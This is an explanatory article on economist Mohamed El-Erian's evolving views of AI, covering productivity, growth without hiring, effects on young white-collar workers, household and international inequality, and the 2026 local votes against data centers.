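# Mohamed El-Erian on AI, jobs and inequality

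## Who El-Erian is and how his view of AI took shape

Mohamed El-Erian is an economist and investor who often writes and speaks about the world economy. Since 2023 he has argued that artificial intelligence can lift growth and living standards. In late 2025 he added a warning that the growth may come with few new jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor, and that voters may turn against the technology.

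### Career and current posts

El-Erian, the son of an Egyptian diplomat, studied economics at Queens' College, Cambridge, and completed a doctorate at Oxford in 1985. He worked for 15 years at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. InvestmentNews' *Mohamed El-Erian named president of Queens' College at Cambridge University* (2019) lists him as a deputy director there from 1995 to 1997. He joined PIMCO, a large Californian bond manager, in 1999 to run its emerging-markets business. He later headed the company that invests Harvard's endowment, then returned to PIMCO as chief executive and co-chief investment officer from 2007 to 2014. *Multi-Asset Strategy Leaders*, a page from Gramercy, the emerging-markets investment firm he now chairs, gives those dates.

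The Group of Thirty, in *Mohamed A. El-Erian*, credits him with coining the phrase "New Normal" in 2009 for the sluggish growth expected in rich economies after the financial crisis. He had been concerned with slow growth for about fourteen years when generative AI arrived, and he was first drawn to AI as a possible cure for it.

Published biographies disagree about which posts El-Erian still holds, mainly over Queens' College, where he became president in October 2020. The author note under his September 2026 essay, *Mohamed El-Erian finds that while diffusion of AI has been very broad*, and the University of Pennsylvania's Lauder Institute profile, *Mohamed El-Erian*, still list him as president, but both are out of date. The college announced in its *Queens College Appointment Brief President* (2024) that he would retire at the end of September 2025, and the University of Cambridge's *College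 Notices* (2025) record the election of Dame Menna Rawlings as president from the next day.

He is currently Rene M. Kern Practice Professor at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and chief economic adviser at Allianz, the German insurer that owns PIMCO. Both titles appear in a CNBC report of September 2026, which Ya Libnan reposted as *Global bond sell-off likely not over yet* (2026). He has also chaired Gramercy since July 2020, having been an investor in the firm and a senior adviser to it since April 2019 (Gramercy, 2020). He advised GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, until March 2026, according to the fund's *Dr Mohamed El-Erian*. He therefore speaks as a market adviser as well as an academic, and several of his best-known remarks on AI come from conversations about share prices and interest rates.

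### Four terms

*Productivity* here means output per hour of work. A claims handler who used to settle ten claims an hour and now settles twelve has become 20 percent more productive. Over decades, productivity is the biggest factor in how much a country can afford to pay its people.

El-Erian considers AI a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that almost every industry can use, like electricity. By September 2026 he was also repeating a stronger description from James Manyika, a senior Google executive, who told him that AI is becoming an "invention machine for inventions" as AI systems help to improve AI.

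*Displacement* happens when AI does work that people were paid to do, so that an employer needs fewer of them. *Augmentation* happens when AI makes workers better or faster and they keep their jobs. The two are hard to separate because the same software can cause either, depending on how much work the employer can find. Suppose a research tool halves the time a lawyer needs for each case. If the firm can find twice as many cases, the tool augments all its lawyers. Otherwise, it augments half of them and displaces the rest.

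### "An equalizer"

El-Erian gave an early statement of his position on CNN on 13 June 2023, about half a year after the launch of ChatGPT. *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian is excited about AI* (Tayeb, Business Insider, 2023), published the next day, quotes him as saying that "AI is an equalizer more than it is an un-equalizer." He was thinking of poorer households in rich countries and, above all, of people in developing countries. He argued that almost anyone can use the technology and that it can tailor an education to the individual student.

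The low barrier also worried him. When something becomes that easy to make and to use, he said, "people overproduce it and overconsume it". He did not treat every fear about AI as well founded, and recalled that people had once worried about losing mental arithmetic to the calculator.

The equalizer argument is about access, and a cheap chatbot may well give a teenager in a poor country something close to a private tutor. But who gains from a technology also depends on who owns it and whose work it replaces, and easy access determines neither. El-Erian's later warnings about inequality roughly cover what the 2023 argument left out.

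### A way out of low growth

That September, El-Erian published *Permacrisis*, which he wrote with the former British prime minister Gordon Brown, the Nobel laureate Michael Spence and Reid Lidow. In a post for Cambridge University introducing the book, he blamed the world's run of crises on failed approaches to growth, economic management and global governance. *Permacrisis* presents AI as part of the solution.

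The argument depends on a split between two parts of the economy, described in a book passage that Gardels quoted in *AI Is The Way Out Of Low Growth And Inflation*. The tradable sectors sell things that can cross a border, such as manufactured goods and much knowledge work. The non-tradable sectors, which include health care, education, government, retail, hospitality and construction, mostly serve people locally. According to the book, the non-tradable sectors make up two thirds of the United States economy and nearly 80 percent of its employment. These figures imply that a job in the tradable sectors produces about twice as much as one in the non-tradable sectors. The gap is growing because productivity in the non-tradable sectors has been in what the book calls a "backwater" for more than 20 years. In the IMF's *AI's Promise for the Global Economy* (2024), Spence put productivity growth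 in non-tradable services at effectively zero, down from 0.73 percent.

*Permacrisis* warned that this was likely to produce a dual economy of "the have-nots and the have-a-lots". It proposed spreading digital tools, now including AI, into the lagging services. This case for AI is more specific than the usual one. Earlier waves of software helped already productive sectors most, but a system that can read, write and hold a conversation might help a clinic or a council office.

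This remedy is awkward, though, because if most people work in sectors where output per hour has barely moved, raising it there would affect most workers. Gardels, who edits *Noema* magazine and liked the book, noted that whether such growth narrows or widens inequality depends largely on whether AI creates more occupations than it destroys. He cited Goldman Sachs, which expected generative AI to raise global output by 7 percent over a decade but also warned that AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. Other readers doubted that governments would carry out their part of the plan. Kamin (2024), in *Book Review—Permacrisis*, quoted the manifesto's call to imagine durable, inclusive and green growth, with policymakers who coordinate well, and agreed that it was "impossibly ambitious".

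### The conversation with Spence and Manyika

El-Erian and Spence discussed AI and jobs with Manyika in a recorded conversation, "How could AI impact the global economy?", part of Google's video series *Dialogues on Technology and Society*. The series is listed without dates on cotalks.dev, so the conversation's placement here is based on its hopeful tone. The fullest written account is VideoToBlog's *How could AI impact the global economy?*, which software produced from the video. Its quotations from the speakers are a better guide than its commentary.

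El-Erian called AI "what has been called the new electricity" and "a massive productivity enhancement". He said a large productivity shock can raise growth "not only once and for all" but also change its whole trajectory. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, a single 10 percent jump in productivity leaves output 10 percent higher than it would have been, both now and in twenty years. If AI instead raises the growth rate to 3 percent, the gain is barely noticeable in the first year, but after twenty years the economy is about 22 percent larger than it would have been, and the gap keeps growing. It is this lasting rise in growth that could shrink public debts relative to income. El-Erian told the young that his generation was at least leaving them a tool that might help with the problems it had failed to solve.

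Spence was just as hopeful. He said the US Congressional Budget Office saw the potential for real growth of around 4 percent. At that pace an economy doubles in about 18 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. His condition, "provided it goes through the whole economy", is demanding because it requires AI to succeed in the same services that *Permacrisis* had found stagnant.

Spence was more guarded about employment. He said the effect on work depends "in the long run on elasticities of demand", which measure how strongly buyers respond to price. If a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2.

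Suppose 100 bookkeepers each finish 10 sets of accounts a week, 1,000 in all, at $100 a set. AI then doubles each bookkeeper's output to 20 sets. If wages are the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $50. The number of jobs then depends on how many more customers the lower price attracts.

| Sets of accounts demanded at $50 | Bookkeepers needed | Change in jobs |
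|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 75 | −25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 150 | +50 |

In the first row, demand has grown by half but a quarter of the jobs have gone, because demand has to grow as fast as productivity to keep employment level. In general, if productivity rises by a factor *g*, the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level and the elasticity is a constant *e*, then employment changes by a factor of *g* to the power (*e* − 1). Employment therefore rises when *e* is above 1 and falls when *e* is below 1.

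The example makes AI look better for jobs by assuming that competition forces firms to pass on their savings and that wages are the only cost. Without what Spence called "enough competition", a firm could hold its price at $100, sell the same 1,000 sets with 50 bookkeepers, and keep the savings as profit. Wages are also rarely the only cost. If half of the $100 goes on rent and software, doubling each bookkeeper's output cuts the price only to $75, but demand must still double to save every job, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4.

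But customers who pay less for bookkeeping have more money to spend on other things, so jobs lost in one trade can reappear in another. A fall in bookkeeping jobs is therefore weak evidence about overall employment. Still, Spence's phrase was "in the long run", and bookkeepers who are out of work now can't wait years for new demand to appear.

El-Erian told the audience, "Don't focus only on economics. Look at the social and the political," because a problem solved only in economic terms "seems simple". The table above is simple in this way, because it counts 25 jobs but doesn't show whether the people who held them live in the same town or how they will vote.

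According to VideoToBlog, he also compared the danger of overusing AI with securitization before 2008. Securitization bundles loans, such as mortgages, into securities that investors can buy. It spread risk usefully at first, but lenders who could sell a loan on had less reason to care whether the borrower would repay. They made too many bad loans, and the losses helped cause the global financial crisis. VideoToBlog does not quote him directly making the comparison, but it matches what he had said on CNN about overproduction and overconsumption, and it would come naturally to someone who was running a bond house when the market collapsed. The analogy is suggestive but a bit loose, because bad mortgages had a definite price when they failed, and it is less obvious what in AI corresponds to them.

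### The turn in late 2025

As late as October 2025, El-Erian was still optimistic about AI's overall effect on the economy and expected investors to be the ones hurt. ThinkAdvisor's *Mohamed El-Erian AI bubble is rational* (2025) quoted him as expecting only "a handful of winners" among AI companies, with some of the investment ending badly, "but overall for the economy, this is good news".

El-Erian (2025) turned to workers in an essay from the same autumn, *As Growth Decouples From Employment, the Fed Faces a Trilemma*. He pointed out that US output was growing strongly while job creation was falling. He mentioned AI's promise only as one of several explanations analysts were offering, alongside deregulation and the crackdown on immigration. His main concern was what the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should do about interest rates.

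AI soon became a main theme of El-Erian's commentary. On 7 November, Jain (2025) reported in *El-Erian Warns Failure To Work 'With' AI Risks Fueling Political, Social Opposition* that he was urging people, companies and governments to put the technology to good use before opposition to it built up. By 19 December, he was calling the separation of employment from growth "unsettling" and now traced it to AI, according to Jain (2025) in *El-Erian Sees A New 'Unsettling' Economic Risk Emerging In 2026*.

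El-Erian still believed in AI-led growth. In *Beware of central economic forecasts for 2026*, he kept robust, AI-led expansion as the plausible middle path between a productivity miracle and a much worse outcome. But his view of what could go wrong even if AI succeeded had changed. In 2023 he warned that people would use AI too much. From the end of 2025 he warned of jobless growth, in which an economy expands while creating few or no jobs, and this became one of his main themes.

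## Growth without hiring: his claim about jobs and white-collar work

El-Erian made his argument about jobs in three essays between autumn 2025 and February 2026. The argument began as a puzzle about interest rates and became a claim about how many workers the economy needs.

### Three essays

The essay on the Fed's "trilemma" opens with the Phillips curve, the supposed trade-off between unemployment and inflation. When unemployment is low, employers have to compete for workers, so wages rise and prices follow. The United States had recently departed from this pattern, with inflation falling from above 9 percent in 2022 to about 3 percent in 2025 while unemployment stayed near 4 percent. El-Erian attributed this partly to a larger workforce, as people returned to work after the pandemic and immigration reached a record.

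By autumn 2025, El-Erian saw strong growth in GDP (the economy's total output) alongside falling job creation, an unusual mix he calls *decoupling*. It left the Fed with three conflicting aims. Cutting interest rates would support hiring, but inflation was still above target, and lower rates could also feed a bubble in share prices, which were already at record highs.

In the December essay, El-Erian described three possible futures for 2026 and gave the middle one, a fairly strong "Goldilocks-lite" economy, a probability of no more than 50 percent. Even in that case, he wrote, growth might come with "a relatively stagnant labor market", which would deepen the K-shaped economy, where richer households pull away from the rest.

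El-Erian does not name a cause in his passage on decoupling, and the link to AI in Jain's report on the essay is Jain's wording. But El-Erian drew a similar link himself in a television interview that Stockology Insider posted as *Mohamed El-Erian Warns of Dangerous GDP-Employment Gap* (2025). He said the decoupling was accelerating "because of innovation". He replied "I worry about that a great deal" when the host asked whether unemployment and growth could rise together.

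The third essay appeared in the Financial Times in February 2026. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm that summarized it, lists three causes of weak hiring:

- **Front-running.** Employers hold back hiring now because they expect AI to do the work later.
- **Overhiring.** Companies that took on too many people after the pandemic are still correcting the excess.
- **Policy uncertainty.** Firms can't plan, so they put off adding staff.

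He also argued that this slowdown "may well last longer" than earlier ones, because AI adoption has only begun and robotics and quantum computing are coming next.

Two of these causes should fade by themselves, since the correction ends when payrolls are back to the right size and uncertainty can lift. Front-running also has a limit, because a firm that leaves a post empty must eventually have AI do the work or hire someone. His forecast of a longer slowdown therefore depends on AI soon becoming good enough to do the work of the posts that employers are leaving empty.

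El-Erian says little about who will lose out. In the trilemma essay and the television interview, he did not forecast how many jobs would be lost or single out white-collar or entry-level work. 4 Corner Resources reports no such forecast from the Financial Times article either. His argument applies to white-collar work mainly through front-running, in which employers leave posts empty in anticipation of AI. Those are likely to be office posts, because today's AI is best at work done with text, code and figures.

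### The arithmetic of jobless growth

GDP equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. For small changes, the growth rates add up:

GDP growth ≈ employment growth + growth in output per worker

If employment grows by 0.5 percent and output per worker by 2.5 percent, GDP grows by about 3 percent. (The exact figure is 1.005 × 1.025 − 1, or 3.01 percent.)

If growth has decoupled from employment, then by definition output per worker is rising quickly. El-Erian was hoping for this in 2023. It becomes bad news when people who want work can't find it, or when the gains go to too few people.

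The identity also shows that front-running can explain missing jobs but not strong growth, because an empty post produces nothing. Something else has to raise output per worker, such as better tools, harder work by existing staff, or a shift toward industries that produce a lot with few people.

Whether weak job creation leaves people out of work depends on how fast the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) is growing. The United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025. Suppose a country starts a year with a labor force of 170 million and 4 percent unemployment, then adds that many jobs over the year.

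| Change in the labor force over the year | People unemployed at the end | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1.7 million | 8.3 million | 4.8% |
| Stays the same | 6.6 million | 3.9% |
| Shrinks by 1 million | 5.6 million | 3.3% |

The same hiring figure accompanies a marked rise in unemployment in the first row and a tight labor market in the last.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2026 that US job creation had been near zero over the previous year, "as has labor force growth". Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, called this a delicate balance that a shock could easily upset. Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics put break-even hiring, the number of new jobs that keeps unemployment steady, close to zero, according to Ma (2026), in *Top analyst warns the economy is figuring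 out how to grow*. He pointed to an aging native-born population and to net immigration that had fallen to as little as 160,000 a year, from more than 3 million a few years earlier.

### Is the decoupling real, and will it last?

Revisions to the jobs data have strengthened El-Erian's case. The Labor Department first counted 584,000 new jobs for 2025, then cut the figure to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The revised figure is about 15,000 jobs a month, or annual growth of roughly 0.1 percent in a payroll of nearly 160 million.

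The growth side of the claim is weaker for that year. El-Erian was right that the middle of 2025 was strong, with GDP growing at an annual rate of 4 percent in the second quarter. But the rate was only 0.1 percent in the first quarter and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to figures charted by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Weak hiring in those two quarters would be unsurprising, since output hardly grew.

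The evidence from 2026 is better. GDP grew at annual rates of 2.5 percent in the first quarter and 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Growth then rose to 4.3 percent in the third. The average of 3 percent is close to the 3.1 percent that the economist James Hamilton gives as the norm since 1947 in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Job gains averaged 71,000 a month through November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), or about half a percent a year. Growth in output per worker therefore accounted for roughly five sixths of GDP growth. That is a decoupling in El-Erian's sense, although hiring was faster than in 2025 and nearly twice the under 40,000 a month that Oxford Economics had forecast.

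The latest US jobs report, for November, divided economists. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from September and October. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by 178,000 that month, bringing its decline over the year to a million. Rainey (2026) collected the reactions in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

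Hourly wages rose by only 3 percent over the year, while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Long noted that this was the slowest wage growth in more than five years. If employers were running out of workers, they would be bidding up pay. So although a shrinking labor force probably explains why unemployment has stayed low, employers don't seem desperate for staff.

El-Erian's central forecast for 2026 was steady growth with a sluggish labor market, and it has held up well. He also said on television that he worried unemployment would rise while the economy grew, but it has fallen from 4.4 percent at the end of 2025.

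Slow job growth could also persist for reasons he did not stress. An aging population will keep the labor force from growing much for years, whatever happens to AI, unless immigration recovers or more people of working age take jobs. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas spoke of "a new normal where job growth is quite slow", with productivity making up for more of the shortfall. His version is far less gloomy than El-Erian's own "New Normal".

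### How much of it is AI?

The fall in immigration alone could account for much of the slowdown in job growth. Net inflows have fallen by nearly 3 million a year from their peak. If half of those people would have worked, the economy is gaining about 1.4 million fewer workers a year than at the peak. Annual job gains fell by about 1.3 million between 2024 and 2025. The match is rough, because immigration fell over several years and immigrants also create jobs by spending money, but it leaves less of the slowdown to attribute to AI.

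Rising output per worker needs a separate explanation, and AI is again only one candidate. Barr noted that productivity growth had been high for five years. It picked up when the pandemic labor shortage pushed firms to invest in labor-saving equipment, and a surge of new businesses helped. Generative AI had spread too little to explain most of the growth. In December 2025, only 17 percent of businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Barr concluded that AI had not yet substantially affected total employment, though it might be starting to hurt young people in some fields.

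AI also raises GDP before it takes over any work, because building data centers counts as output. Brown attributed part of the strong third quarter to this investment. After the first estimate, Hamilton had cautioned that its net contribution was more modest because so much of the equipment was imported. The construction also creates jobs, and Rainey credited AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. This kind of growth needs relatively few workers per dollar spent, but not because AI is replacing them.

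The case that AI is contributing to growth without hiring is stronger in white-collar industries. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, examined finance, insurance, information and professional services. Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and then fell slightly, while their output kept rising. Ma quotes him as calling AI "a plausible contributor", though the data could not isolate its role.

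The timing of the peak supports the AI explanation less than it seems to. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, too late to have stopped the month's hiring, and companies had only begun to experiment with it when employment started to slip. Sharp interest rate rises by the Fed and overhiring during the pandemic may also have led firms to cut staff. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics accepted overhiring as the likely reason for the earlier cuts in information and communications technology. That explanation becomes less convincing with each year that passes, however, and the cuts had continued while the sector boomed. In comments that Ma reported, Brown took this as a sign that AI was contributing heavily to productivity.

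The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) that used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divided them into five groups, and compared employment across groups and ages.

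Across all ages, the study found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest, a gap of 19 percent. This gap is the study's headline figure, and it was 15 percent in the data to July 2025.

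About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the gap does not mean that 19 percent of jobs were lost. The exposed group is also a small part of the workforce, so even a large effect on it would barely change national employment.

Two other findings fit El-Erian's account well. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, with layoffs contributing little, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Front-running would reduce hiring in exposed work, but so would AI that already does the junior work. Payroll records can't show whether a manager left a post empty because AI can do the job now or because it might next year.

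Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt young workers most in the jobs that AI automates. Researchers using other data have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. AI probably caused some of the gap, but nobody has yet shown how much.

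El-Erian himself later argued, in September 2026, that AI had spread broadly but not deeply and had yet to change much of how people work. If so, AI can't explain much of the two-year rise in output per worker, and its effect on jobs so far would have to come largely through employers' expectations.

### Between Amodei and McCrory

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more alarmed and specific than El-Erian. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces how Amodei's views have shifted since. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he sounded calmer and suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people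 would expand the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. By June he was again warning that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

The calmer version of his claim depends on the elasticity of demand that Spence described, and sales of most products seem unlikely to rise tenfold.

The best argument for Amodei's alarm is about what AI will be able to do, so employment figures from 2026 can't settle it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A true general substitute for people could do the new tasks too, so the money that customers saved on bookkeeping might pay for more AI instead of more workers. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, but the early end of its range has already passed, with unemployment at 4.2 percent in June 2026.

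Peter McCrory, Amodei's own head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised unemployment. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age who had jobs was near its highest in decades. Most tellingly, unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. McCrory attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and experts get more out of it than novices do. He expected no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI over the following year.

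This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but weaker evidence about hiring. A graduate who has never had an office job isn't counted among the unemployed from exposed occupations, and one who settles for bar work counts as employed. McCrory's comparison could therefore show no problem even as the Stanford gap widened. AI can also reduce the number of people an employer wants without doing every task in a job.

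Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford study, combines both findings. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction". By 2030 he expects much more capable AI, faster productivity growth and an unemployment rate within its historical range. He reasons that firms can use AI to extend what people do, which can raise both employment and productivity. But he called the effects on entry-level work "real, persistent and widening", and warned that companies that stop hiring beginners will later lack experienced people. If he is right, front-running will hurt employers as well as young workers.

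El-Erian is closer to Brynjolfsson than to Amodei. He and Brynjolfsson both expect AI to raise productivity and to hurt workers through reduced hiring rather than mass layoffs. But Brynjolfsson finds a problem for people starting careers in certain occupations, while El-Erian describes an economy that may need fewer additional workers in general. The evidence so far favors Brynjolfsson's narrower claim. If El-Erian is right, the problem should spread to experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI, but they showed no comparable problem through June 2026.

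## Inequality between households and countries, and the political backlash

El-Erian expects that when an economy grows without hiring, much of the extra income will go to people who are already well off, while many poorer households will first notice AI through higher bills.

### How the gap widens at home

The *K-shaped economy* is named for the letter's two arms, one rising for richer households and one falling for poorer ones. El-Erian (2026) warned in a January essay that this divergence was turning affordability into "a volatile political and social flashpoint". He saw its influence in the Trump administration's new attention to housing and energy.

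Jobless growth helps sustain that grievance. Employers who don't need more staff have little reason to raise pay, so people who live on wages fall behind when prices rise. Shareholders do better, because a company that produces more with the same payroll usually earns more profit. If AI lifts share prices by 20 percent, a household with $500,000 in shares gains $100,000, one with $5,000 gains $1,000, and one with no shares gains nothing.

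Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, made a similar point about ownership in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported. He warned that AI could speed up "K-shaped outcomes" by concentrating wealth among a few companies and their investors. BlackRock has a financial interest in this diagnosis because it earns fees when more people invest, but the diagnosis could still be right.

The K-shaped split between households is hard to see in spending figures, a problem that Patterson and Mallaby discuss in *K-Shaped Everything + Affordability Crisis + Trump vs. Mamdani Populism* for the Council on Foreign Relations. El-Erian noted that low-income Americans kept spending through 2025 despite high prices and mounting debt. Sales figures largely fail to distinguish spending funded by credit card debt from spending funded by a raise.

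### Mortgages and electricity bills

In September, El-Erian described two ways in which AI could hurt even households that never use it and whose jobs it doesn't touch.

One way AI investment affects households is through the bond market. Governments and companies were already borrowing heavily when the hyperscalers, the giant technology firms that build data centers, sharply increased their own borrowing. Some large foreign buyers of US securities, including Japan, China and the Gulf countries, also seem less keen to buy. With more bonds for sale and fewer eager buyers, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Mortgage rates tend to follow the yield on ten-year government bonds, so home buyers pay more as well, an effect economists call *crowding out*.

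It is unclear how much of the increase comes from AI. El-Erian (2026), in *The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets*, put the 30-year mortgage rate at 7.50 percent in mid-November. At that rate, a $300,000 loan costs about $2,098 a month. If AI borrowing accounted for a quarter of a percentage point of the rate, it would add about $51 to the monthly payment. El-Erian does not estimate AI's share and calls the hyperscalers' borrowing only "a factor". When the ten-year yield jumped from 4.86 to 5.14 percent in one week that month, he mainly blamed a disappointing inflation report.

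The mortgage channel also doesn't reach many of the poorest households, because they rent. Owners with fixed-rate loans keep their old payments, so the cost falls mostly on people who are about to buy. El-Erian said in a CNBC interview in October that tighter money would weigh more on housing and consumer credit than on big technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *El-Erian Says AI Companies Face a Sharper Test as Market Matures* (2026).

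His claim about poorer households fits electricity better. Grid operators have to expand their networks to serve data centers and have typically spread the cost over all their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. If a household earns $30,000 a year and pays $150 a month for power, a 10 percent price rise takes 0.6 percent of its income. For a household that earns $150,000 and pays $250, the same rise takes 0.2 percent.

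El-Erian limits this claim to "certain parts" of the United States. Regulators can also change who pays. Oregon now requires sites that use 20 megawatts or more to cover their own share of the costs, and the state's largest power provider has raised data centers' bills by 30 percent.

### Costs first, benefits later

El-Erian thinks that AI could eventually ease low growth, high debt, climate change and extreme inequality, but that building and deploying it could make them worse in the meantime. He calls this timing problem a "classic intertemporal mismatch".

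Suppose AI costs a household $500 a year for five years and then adds $1,000 a year to its income. The household comes out ahead during the eighth year. By then its members will have voted in three or four congressional elections, at least two of them before they gained anything.

That example assumes that the people who pay are also the people who gain. A tenant with a higher power bill today may never own shares or have a job that AI makes more productive, in which case waiting won't help. El-Erian's phrase makes the problem sound like one of timing, but his account of the K-shaped economy implies that it is also one of distribution.

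El-Erian worries more about these near-term harms than about the risk that AI could cause human extinction, although he calls it "obviously important". He thinks fears about these harms are already affecting politics and could slow the adoption of AI.

### Can AI still be an equalizer?

None of this contradicts El-Erian's 2023 description of AI as an equalizer, since the same household can get a cheap AI tutor and a higher electricity bill. But his claim now depends on what people do with the technology. Jain reported that by November 2025 El-Erian was warning that a failure to work with AI would "unleash those characteristics of AI that exacerbate inequality". This conditional claim is more plausible but harder to prove wrong, because he could explain either outcome.

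Some economists are more hopeful about wages. David Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, argued that AI could help people with less training do work that now requires expensive experts. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found some support for this among more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, with large gains for novices and little for the most experienced. This narrows the productivity gap among people who already have the job, but a firm whose novices learn faster may need fewer of them. That would fit the drop in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI.

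Other economists expect competition to pass the gains on to customers. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, rivals will erode today's profits, and poorer households will get cheaper services. But this still depends on Spence's condition of "enough competition." Cheaper legal advice would also do little for a family that spends most of its income on housing, food and power.

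### Gaps between countries

El-Erian distinguishes *working on AI* (building it) from *working with AI* (using it well across the economy). In the January essay he wrote, without giving figures, that the West was "falling behind China and parts of the Middle East" in working with AI, and that this gap would determine who dominates the next phase of productivity growth.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) supports him on the Middle East but not on China. The company estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States and a much lower share in China. These estimates rely on data from Microsoft's own products, so they may miss much of the use of Chinese apps. The number of users is also a poor measure of what El-Erian has in mind, because a company can reorganize a factory around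 AI without adding many users.

El-Erian hopes that poorer countries can use AI to skip stages of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. In an essay that grew out of a World Bank keynote in July 2025, he called AI a "rare opportunity" for them but said that success was "far from automatic". They could fall further behind unless they spread the technology efficiently and fairly, starting with health and education.

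So far, richer countries are using AI more. Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in the Global North used it, compared with 14 percent in the Global South, and that the gap had grown during 2025. The Center for Global Development attributes the rich countries' lead partly to better digital infrastructure and data systems. According to a World Bank blog post, AI could also erode the competitive edge of economies that rely on cheap labor. In Manila, for example, chatbots can help clinics but can also do the work of call centers.

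### The data-center votes

In the September essay, El-Erian wrote that both major US parties were "leaning into the populist side of the debate". *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Residents in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta project.

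Towns that hold such votes are not typical. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, so many of these towns already had organized opponents. Yet national opinion looks similar. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters in the local contests rejected data centers, and in an NBC News exit poll 76 percent said they would oppose one in their community.

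El-Erian's claim about both parties fits local politics better than it fits the national Republican leadership. Democrats who had campaigned against the data-center build-out won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, the defeated Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had also told regulators in September to halt data-center permits. In Ohio, the bipartisan movement Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

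President Trump, however, remained a vocal supporter of data centers, and TechRadar reported that he had attacked communities that block them. He did get technology companies to sign a pledge to pay for their own electricity.

In his newsletter of 7 November, El-Erian wrote that the Democratic takeover of Congress had raised doubts about the "let it rip" approach to AI in the United States. The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index had just suffered its largest one-day loss since March 2020, but it then had its best week since August.

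### Bills, water or jobs?

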